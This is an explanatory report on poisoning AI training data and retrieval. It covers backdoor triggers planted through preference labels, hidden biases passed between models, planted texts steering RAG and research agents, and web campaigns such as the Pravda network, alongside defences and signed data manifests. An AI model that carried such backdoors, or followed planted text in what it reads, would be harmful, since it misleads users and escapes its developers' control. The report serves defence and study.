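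As few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, could plant a consistent bias. With that many, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest model. The attack could also succeed when every poisoned example had a correct label, so checking only the labels would not have caught it. Deleting the examples that the model fit worst removed much of the poison, along with a moderate amount of good data.

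Preference data gives an attacker less control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some harmful requests and labels the more harmful answer as better. They used a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic. A reward model trained on clean data ranked the safer answer higher about 75% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 210, reduced this to 44% on requests containing the secret word. The reward model stayed accurate on requests without the word even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

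Corrupting the chatbot itself took about ten times as much poison. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons before the finished chatbot would reliably comply with harmful requests that contained the word. Annotators cannot write the answers that the model learns from during reinforcement learning. The model produces its own, and the poisoned reward model has to favour the harmful ones often enough to change the chatbot's behaviour. The 5% figure depends on the developer reusing the annotators' requests at that stage. Less poison was enough if training lasted longer or the attacker aimed at a single subject, such as murder.

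Five per cent of this dataset is about 2,100 comparisons. At one a minute, a single annotator could produce them in a 35-hour week, so capping each person's share of the labels would be useful. Rando and Tramèr used one dataset size, so their results don't show whether a larger dataset would require more poisoned labels.

### Overlapping labels and known answers

Buyers and vendors commonly check annotators by giving the same item to several people and comparing the labels, and by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Both methods catch careless work. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items and gets half of those guesses wrong would make about five mistakes on 50 hidden test questions, while a careful one might make one.

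In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the dishonest annotator labels every item honestly unless it contains a secret word. The test questions don't contain that word, so the annotator would make no more mistakes on them than a careful one.

Overlap works better against this attack, provided somebody other than the author of a request labels the answers. In Anthropic's dataset, one person did both. If three annotators chosen at random label each item and the majority wins, a poisoned label gets through only if at least two of the three are in on the attack. When a share p of annotators are hostile, the chance of this is

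3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.05 that is about 0.7%, down from 5%, though the buyer pays for three times as many labels. An attacker would also struggle to stay hidden if the team checked who was outvoted on which items. But honest people often disagree about which of two answers is better, so being outvoted occasionally doesn't show that an annotator is malicious.

This calculation assumes that annotators work independently. Anyone paid by the item has a reason to paste the questions into a chatbot, and if all three do so, their labels will agree. They will probably also do well on the questions with known answers. People who had stopped doing the work would then score best on both checks, and the buyer would own model-written data recorded as human-written.

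### A break-in at a data vendor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to OODA Loop's brief on the company. In April 2026 Mercor confirmed a major data breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers had exploited LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for connecting programs to AI services. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and a lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud, according to The Next Web (2026). In its notice to those affected, Mercor confirms that an intruder downloaded data from its systems. Reports that the intruder also took customers' datasets remain unconfirmed.

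Nobody has reported that the intruder changed any data, but the breach still matters to buyers. Someone who can read a vendor's files may also be able to change them, and a later attacker could use stolen datasets and labelling rules to learn what normal data looks like and which tests it has to pass. When checking whether data has changed, a buyer's own earlier copies are a safer reference than the vendor's hashes, but they only cover data that has already arrived.

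### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Buying data from a model avoids dishonest annotators, but the data can pass on the model's own traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a language model, the teacher, a *system prompt* (standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's request) telling it to love owls. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, discarded every reply that contained anything else, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student was never given the system prompt, but after this training it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

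Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. It occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. When the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, the preference hardly passed to the student.

Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about a single small step of training, which requires a shared starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose parameters have changed by a small amount u, and that this change includes the love of owls. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Ju. A training step that reduces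 the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJu. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

uᵀJᵀJu = |Ju|²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. The lists of numbers have this effect as long as the two models respond to them differently. If the student starts from another model, the difference between its parameters and the teacher's is no longer small, and the argument fails.

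In most of the experiments, though, the teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its system prompt. Blank and colleagues therefore looked at *activations*, the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it works. They found that the system prompt shifts these by a nearly constant amount, which a single set of numbers can describe. Researchers call this set a *steering vector* because adding it to the activations steers the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists gave the student a similar vector.

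Two experiments tested this explanation. Removing the vector while the teacher was writing, but keeping the system prompt, eliminated nearly all of the data's effect. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the new preference. The explanation also predicts which preferences will pass to a student. For four animals, adding the vector directly to the original model did not change its preferences, and none of the four preferences passed. Different models represent the same idea by different vectors, which would explain why the effect rarely crosses between models.

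### Whether the effect is fragile

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is too unstable to be a reliable channel. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how many extra parameters there are. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training, but in 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt.

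Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and found that the pattern across ranks came from using the same learning rate for all of them. With a separate learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned one did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. For higher ranks, repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was less effective than showing 25,800 different lists twice.

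In these experiments, low ranks and penalties on large parameter changes strengthened the transfer of unwanted habits, although both are ordinary precautions that keep a model close to its starting point. This may be because they favour simple changes, and a single preference is a simple change. Two customers who train with different settings could therefore get very different models from the same dataset, so data that tests as safe for one may not be safe for the other.

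Most of this research concerns favourite animals, and demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). But in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment, though success was sensitive to the exact set-up. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model reword ordinary sentences. Its preference for an animal passed through faithful paraphrases, even of sentences that criticised that animal.

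### Phantom Transfer

A lab that trains its model on another company's data seemed fairly safe from subliminal learning because the two models differ. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related effect that crosses between different models. Their data resembles what a buyer might order, with short answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000. The teacher model had a hidden bias toward Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed every answer that a keyword list or a language model connected with the target.

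The researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never did, while students trained on the filtered data often did, whether the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With 20,000 examples from Gemma 3, the share of answers naming Reagan was 96% for Qwen3, 74% for Llama 3.1 and 6% for the newer Gemma 4. For Catholicism, the shares were 12%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. One combination failed, as GPT-4.1 did not produce effective data in favour of Stalin. In a separate test with 30 public figures, larger versions of Gemma 3 took on more of the preferences than smaller ones.

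The researchers then tried eleven defences on the data. One was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The others included comparing word frequencies with a clean dataset, having another model rewrite every answer, and giving a language model a full description of the attack and its target so that it could remove suspicious examples. These are the results for two of them, with Gemma 3 as the teacher:

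| Student | Target | Random deletion | Judge with full description | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
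| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target, though it caught every example in several older attacks. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the judge, since the average over the eight rows falls only from 58% to 51%. Rewriting lowers the average substantially, to 36%, although it did not work for the United Kingdom on the smaller model. With 50 questions, each percentage can easily be seven points off by chance, so small differences in the table mean little.

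Four of the other defences, including the spectral signatures that had worked against image backdoors, look for unusual records in numerical representations of the text. None stopped the attack. These methods detect a poisoned minority by its distance from a clean majority, but here every example came from the biased teacher, so their failure is weak evidence of how they would perform if one supplier in ten were hostile.

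### Auditing the finished model

Testing the trained model caught more than filtering the data did. Draganov and colleagues asked Gemma 3 models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged the model trained on pro-Reagan data in 100% of trials, but it also flagged the clean model in 30%. Petri, an automated tool that interviews a model at length, gave the two models about the same score. Writing the first few words of an answer and letting the model finish it gave mixed results.

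The audits did worse when the preference was conditional. The researchers made a dataset of 50,000 examples, half of them poisoned, that led models to favour Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan. An auditor who doesn't mention Reagan sees little unusual. Training models to favour Reagan when a request mentioned Catholicism worked much less well, which suggests that an attacker can't plant just any combination of trigger and preference.

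The experiments have other limits. The planted preferences were simple, and a liking for Catholicism is very different from a willingness to sabotage a customer's software. All the answers were very short, and the researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning. They did not formally test whether a person reading the data would notice anything.

### Reading a dataset as a whole

Feng and colleagues describe later studies in which people and language models could often identify the hidden preference by reading the examples. Draganov's group had acknowledged something similar in its first post on the subject, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*. Its pro-New York examples repeatedly mentioned public transport as a recommendation, and its pro-Stalin examples were full of the phrase "forging ahead". On this view, the preference passes between models because it is in the meaning of the words, which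 all models learn. Subliminal learning through numbers would then be a different effect. It remains unclear why the preference still passed after the informed judge removed many of the suggestive examples.

A likely reason is that each answer carries too little of the slant for anyone to recognise. Suppose the slant shifts some measurement of an answer, such as how British its vocabulary is, by one fiftieth of the normal variation between answers. That shift is too small to detect in a single answer. But the average of 52,000 answers varies by chance about 228 times less than a single answer does (228 is the square root of 52,000), so the shift in the average is about 4.6 times its normal chance variation and easy to detect.

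Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, built a detector on this principle. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the list for a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 words closest to that average. When the clean model was an unbiased copy of the teacher, these included a word related to the true target in 97% of cases and a word related to a wrong target in 7%. When the clean answers came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

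This test takes few resources for the bank to run and doesn't require guessing the target, but it needs a clean model to answer the same questions. It shows only the subject of a slant, not its direction, so data that argues against the monarchy may look like data that argues for it. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with one target each.

Other detectors measure how well a hidden instruction would explain the text. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) used a *base model*, one with no post-training, to tell the answers of a model with a secretly harmful system prompt from those of a model without one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a base model from the same family as the model that wrote the answers scored 0.94, and one from another family scored 0.82. Ordinary chat models from another family did much worse.

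A developer can also intervene during training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, added a penalty on the direction in which a hidden trait pulls the student. It cut the share of malicious responses that passed from teacher to student from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The general penalties that Feng and colleagues tried had the opposite effect, which suggests that the penalty works because it targets that direction. A buyer who doesn't know which trait to look for would have to guess what to target.

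### What happens when a buyer mixes suppliers

Souly and colleagues found that a trigger needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. Phantom Transfer seems to depend instead on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with twice as many of each.

A reader's comment on the researchers' second post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, offers an explanation. Every clean answer shows the model its normal attitude, so training on clean answers counteracts a shift in attitude, but it doesn't counteract a trigger that those answers never contain. On this account, the effect depends on the poisoned share of the examples relevant to the behaviour, and for a general liking, every example in the dataset is relevant.

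The explanation fits the planted preferences that faded in the study of web comments, but the direct evidence is limited to one student model, one target and a doubling of the dataset. The post also reports that a mixture of half open-ended poisoned answers and half clean ones had no effect, which shows that clean data weakened the attack. So two mixtures with 40% poison may have matched because neither had much effect. The number of examples probably matters too, since Feng and colleagues got stronger transfer from more lists when all the lists came from the biased teacher.

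Mixing suppliers therefore helps against a general slant but not against a backdoor. Suppose the bank buys its 10,000 examples in equal parts from ten vendors, each with a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2% for a single vendor, but usually only a tenth of the data is affected, whereas a single compromised vendor could affect all of it. A general slant would probably fade at that dilution, but a trigger would not, because 1,000 examples are far more than the 50 to 90 that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo. Buying from ten vendors instead of one would therefore make a backdoor about nine times as likely.

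Mixing also makes a slant harder to find. If one vendor supplies a tenth of the data and only its examples carry the slant, the overall average shifts a tenth as much as that vendor's own average. Testing that vendor's examples separately gives a signal about three times as strong as testing the pool, despite the smaller sample, so the bank should test each delivery before merging it.

The bank could also keep the suppliers' data separate for longer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for cases where several datasets serve the same task and a minority carry a hidden trait. The method trains a model on each dataset and combines the models as they generate text, so that the trait does not show in the output, although each model trained on a bad dataset still learns it. Like voting among models, this requires more computing for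 every answer and assumes that most of the datasets are clean. Ten vendors that all get their answers from the same chatbot count as one supplier, and the bank can't tell from the answers alone that they share a source.

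## Manipulation of public web content observed so far, 2023 to 2026

Researchers did most of the poisoning in the last two sections on their own copies of the data, but outsiders have also tried to influence AI systems through the public web. The evidence for such a case can show that somebody placed the content, that a developer or search engine collected it, or that a system behaved differently because of it. It is easy to confirm that a page exists but much harder to show that it changed a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot might have made the same mistake without it. Some opportunities for poisoning seem to have gone unused. Carlini and colleagues, for example, found no expired domain that somebody had bought to poison an image dataset.

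### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the network's effect on chatbots and reported the results in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025; full text in the AI Incident Database). The report cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the English-language sites has about 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably writing for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

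NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. One asked a neutral question, one was worded as if the claim were true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in each of two cities.

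| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The two teams found links to the network about equally often. Their results differ mainly in how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods, and much of that gap probably comes from their methods. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to obtain misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues used no such prompts. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each type of prompt, although Sadeghi told DW that the neutral and leading questions also produced false answers. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

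Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to *data voids*, subjects that few reliable sources have covered. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. Questions on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected the answers to both kinds of question.

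This is good evidence that reliable reporting crowds the network out, but weaker evidence about the network's intentions, because a publisher that floods the web on every subject will also show up mainly where nobody else has written. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Lawfare treats some cases as accidental and others as deliberate.

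Neither audit can show how much the network changed the chatbots' answers overall. At least 95 of the 151 false answers in NewsGuard's test contained no link to the network, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In the academic test, 14 of the 21 false answers came from Google's Gemini, which never linked to the network, while Microsoft's Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links. A comparison with equally obscure falsehoods that the network had not published, for example, would have helped.

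The links show that search tools collected the articles, and some answers clearly relied on them. In answers to NewsGuard, four chatbots cited the Pravda network for the claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, which came from a staged video. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had also used the sites as sources, which gives the material another way into training data. But there is no direct evidence that the network has changed a model through training.

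In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false claims from NewsGuard's audit and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). The chatbots may have improved, or the audit's publicity about the claims may have led people to publish corrections where reliable coverage had been missing. A fair retest would need new claims to distinguish these explanations.

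### Poison as protest

Some people openly poison data to protest against companies that train on their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago built for artists. It alters an image in ways people barely notice, and is meant to teach models trained on the image something false, such as the wrong artistic style. Copies of the file keep the alteration, so any scraper that takes the image collects it too.

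Many artists have used Nightshade, but its effect on commercial image generators is unknown. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of the subject, says that nobody can prove a wide effect, partly because large AI companies rarely comment, and that altering files one at a time limits the scale. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that developers filter and clean their data before training. Other tools, such as Nepenthes, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. These tools mainly waste their time, and any poisoning is a side effect.

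Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to serve faulty code to AI companies' crawlers, in the hope that models will learn from it. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and Futurism repeated the claim. There is evidence that people have placed the content, but nobody has published how many websites take part, how much of the code has entered a training corpus, or whether any model writes worse code as a result.

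Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, and clean code dilutes that kind of poison, so the 250-document result for backdoors doesn't apply. To supply 0.1% of a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, the protesters would have to get 11 billion tokens past the developers' filters.

### Answers that changed within days

The protest with the clearest effect did not rely on model training. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum, had been posting absurd claims for months, such as that bricks grow into houses if watered. In June 2026 they invented a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance. One post gave Vance's age at death as 205. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026) reports that AI answers in the search engine DuckDuckGo then repeated the story as fact. Similar claims appeared in the search engine Brave.

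DuckDuckGo's answer cited two sources. One was a site that posed as a local news outlet and had published the story. The other was a real ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it did not mention Trump. According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the company corrected the result and said its system had been "deliberately tricked". There is evidence for every stage of this case, since the posts are public, the answer cited a page that carried the story, and the story was too peculiar for a model to have made it up independently.

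Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a personal web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking. The subject was an ideal data void because nobody else had written about it.

Despite the title of that article, the page can hardly have affected the chatbot's answer through training, because no developer trains and releases a new model in a day. The chatbot retrieved the page when somebody asked the question, and the model did not change. Misleading text can also cause errors when no attacker planted it. Google's AI search summaries once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because the system had found an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

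### Five texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how easily planted texts can control a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. The system's search program converts the question and every text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's (five texts in these experiments).

A planted text therefore has to be close enough to the question for the program to select it, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections and picked a false answer to each. They planted five texts per question, without access to the collection, the search program or the model that would answer. They also tested planted commands, which told the model what to answer instead of giving it false information. These are the success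 rates with Google's PaLM 2 as the model:

| Collection | Texts in the collection | Planted falsehoods | Planted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 97% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 91% | 71% |

The size of the collection gave little protection, because a planted text competes only with other texts on the same question. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection, but they usually filled all or nearly all of the five places in the model's context. This was a severe test, since a system that retrieves 50 texts would also have included genuine ones. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports effective attacks with only one planted text per question.

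These experiments assume that the attacker knows the question and can add to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) dropped both assumptions in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. Its exact searches are unpredictable, but the researchers found that searches on one topic often return the same few Reddit threads, YouTube videos and other pages where anyone can post.

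The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. To avoid misleading real people, they altered search results on their way to the agent instead of changing live web pages. For each topic and agent, they picked the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its search summary.

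- The agents received the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent.
- When they received it, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name.
- Over all runs, that comes to between 22% and 37% of reports.

When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in reports from 30% to 53% of the runs where the text reached the agent. Results varied widely by subject, with an invented roadside-assistance service appearing in 45% to 100% of the reports whose agents had received the page and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

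The researchers chose topics on which people often ask strangers for advice, so the rates for other subjects are probably lower. Forum moderators might also delete such a comment before a search engine finds it. Exposure also differs between commercial products. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, although an agent can read a page without citing it.

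### Companies that want a recommendation

Marketers already sell businesses a service for influencing AI answers, which they call "answer engine optimisation". In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit forum on supplements, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that they did so because companies were coordinating posts there to influence AI answers. Moderators of other forums and Wikipedia editors have also noticed large amounts of promotional text, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

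The moderators' account is good evidence that companies placed the content, but nobody has measured whether ChatGPT or Google then recommended those companies' products. To estimate what such spam could do, Zhang and colleagues planted a recommendation for a nonexistent compound and gave one of their agents 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10% of the total) recommended the compound. That is a high rate for advice that could hurt someone who follows it.

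Manipulation is hard to distinguish from marketing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026) that poisoning groups and brands do much the same thing. A restaurant that describes its food clearly on its own website helps search engines, while one that writes fake customer reviews deceives them, but both texts may look alike to the data consumer. Reddit removes fake posts but has taken no action against r/poisonai because it regards the forum as obvious satire, though an AI system can collect satire without recognising it.

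### Why run-time manipulation costs less and is easier to undo

An attacker trying to influence a model through pretraining may need many thousands of attempts to get enough text past the developer's filters, and may wait a year to see whether the effect survived post-training. When an assistant reads web pages at run time, one comment on the right page may be enough. The attacker can test the assistant the next day and rewrite the comment if the answer hasn't changed.

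The victim can also respond faster. Once the operator blocks the page or its owner deletes the text, the next answer no longer draws on it. Citations usually show which page is responsible, whereas a trained habit is hard to trace to the documents that caused it. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer without changing a model. The fix may take longer if a search engine keeps an old copy or other sites have repeated the story, and a web crawl may have saved the page for future training.

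Correcting a source doesn't undo what people have already done based on the answer. If a fraudulent merchant's page leads the bank's assistant to report that the business is legitimate, and an investigator closes the case on that basis, the thief keeps the money even if the page is taken down that evening.

### Checks on what an assistant reads

Filtering for odd-looking text doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues tried three standard detectors, which flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. The planted passages were slightly more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so these detectors would have removed genuine posts first. Comparing finished reports with clean ones did not expose the attack either, because the planted text changed only a sentence or two of each report.

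A *source allow-list* limits a system to reading named sites. It works better against the Pravda network than a list of banned sites, because the network keeps adding domains. But strangers can write on some well-known sites, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, so the list should depend on who can write to a page. Zhang and colleagues instead blocked eight sites with user-written content. One agent then read an average of 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and a language model's rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that such ratings mostly measure how well a report is written. Blocking these sites also removes first-hand accounts, such as how customers cancelled a contract.

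Requiring *agreement among independent sources* would have stopped the hot-dog ranking, which had only one source. A system can do this by answering the question separately from each page and taking the most common answer, much as the partitioned classifiers vote on a payment. This would have failed in Zou and colleagues' experiments, because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. The system should therefore give each producer one vote. The Pravda network's 150 sites should count as one source, but this is possible only if somebody has discovered that they belong together.

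The system also has to check that each cited page supports the claim, since DuckDuckGo's answer cited a real news report that didn't support its claim. In a data void, the assistant may find only one source, and it should then tell the user so. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines mark such questions with a warning and pass it on to chatbots.

The bank's assistant can't avoid untrusted pages, because its job is to read what merchants publish. It should treat retrieved text as information and never as commands. Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages helps, but a model can fail to obey, so it is safer to limit what the part that reads the page can do. One program could read the merchant's website and return only a few declared fields, such as the business name, address and goods sold, with no power to close a case or send a message. If a sentence on the page ordered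 the assistant to approve the merchant, that program would have no way to carry out the order.

This does not stop false statements, which worked better than commands in all three of Zou and colleagues' collections. If the merchant's page gives a false founding date, the program will copy it into the right field. The case note should therefore record the date as the merchant's claim, with the page's address and the time it was read, and the bank should keep a copy of the page in case the merchant edits it. The investigator can check anything that affects the decision against a source the merchant doesn't control, such as the official company register.

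## Provenance records, signatures and legal duties, 2023 to 2026

A case note that gives a page's address and the time the assistant read it is a small provenance record. A training set needs a record too, covering everything that happened to the data between its source and the training run. For a month of fraud labels from the bank's vendor, it might contain the following:

| Field | Example entry | What the fraud team can do with it |
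|---|---|---|
| Source | Payments from weeks 10 to 13, labelled by investigators 12, 31 and 47 | Find everything one person labelled |
| Time | The date of each label; export on 3 April at 06:00 | Find the rows that a faulty release or a break-in could have affected |
| Collector | The vendor's export program, version 4.2 | Know whom to ask |
| Transformations | Deleted 1,204 duplicate rows; merged "suspected fraud" into "fraud" | Notice that the definition of fraud became looser |
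| Hash of each version | One hash before the changes and one after | Confirm that the record describes the file at hand |

Without the hashes, the record could describe a different file with the same name. With both hashes, the team can also audit the record by repeating the listed changes on the earlier version and checking whether the result matches the later hash. This works for deleting duplicates but not for rewording by a language model, which will probably produce different wording the second time. In that case, the supplier has to keep both versions.

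The NSA advises a dataset's owner to sign the original, and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. If someone permanently resizes or crops an image, the team should store the result as a new entry and document the change.

### Signing a delivery

Suppose the vendor delivers four label files. A *signed manifest* is a list of files and their hashes that carries the supplier's signature, and it lets the fraud team check all four files at once:

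1. The vendor computes the hash of each file and lists it beside the file's name.
2. The vendor's program joins the first two hashes end to end and hashes the result, then does the same with the last two. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them again. Engineers call this final hash the root, and the whole structure a Merkle tree.
3. The vendor signs the root with its private key, a secret number. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without that key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
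4. Once the training job has loaded the files, it computes the hashes and the root again from the bytes in memory, and checks the vendor's signature against the new root.

Now suppose somebody changes a single label in the third file after the vendor has signed. Here are the hashes, each shortened to four invented characters (a real SHA-256 hash has 64):

| | When the vendor signed | When the training job loaded the files |
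|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| File 2 | 40b9 | 40b9 |
| File 3 | e25a | 9d03 |
| File 4 | 18f6 | 18f6 |
| Files 1 and 2 combined | a3d7 | a3d7 |
| Files 3 and 4 combined | 5b0c | f481 |
| Root | 2e96 | c77a |

The vendor signed 2e96, and that signature is not valid for c77a, so the job stops. The team finds the altered file by comparing the two trees from the top. The hash for files 1 and 2 matches but the hash for files 3 and 4 doesn't, and of those two files only file 3 has changed. Finding one altered file among a million takes about 20 steps, because each step halves the number of files left to examine.

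For four files, the vendor could just as well sign the plain list. The tree becomes useful when a job loads only part of a large dataset. To check one file out of a million, the job needs that file, the signed root and 640 bytes of other hashes (20 in all). The full list of hashes would be 32 megabytes.

The intruder in the shared folder could alter file 3 and recompute an unsigned list to match, but couldn't forge the vendor's signature on a signed list. The fraud team has to get the vendor's public key some other way, for instance when it signs the contract, because the intruder could replace a key stored in the folder.

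### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's private key signed exactly these bytes, but it is no evidence that the labels are true or that the data is safe to train on.

Suppose the corrupt investigator falsely clears 500 payments on Wednesday. On Friday the honest vendor, unaware of this, signs the week's files. Every hash matches, the signature is valid, and the bank trains on the false labels. The same would happen if an intruder changed the files on the vendor's server on Thursday.

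Signing earlier helps detect the intruder's changes. If each investigator signs their own labels at the end of the day, labels signed on Wednesday and changed on Thursday will no longer match their signature. The corrupt investigator can still sign false labels, but only under one name. Signatures would also confirm that the investigators' identifiers are genuine, which is necessary to limit each person to one vote when models vote.

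An attacker might also resend last month's delivery with its valid signature, so that the classifier misses a new kind of fraud. The vendor therefore has to put a date or serial number inside the signed list, and the bank has to reject any delivery whose date or number it has already received.

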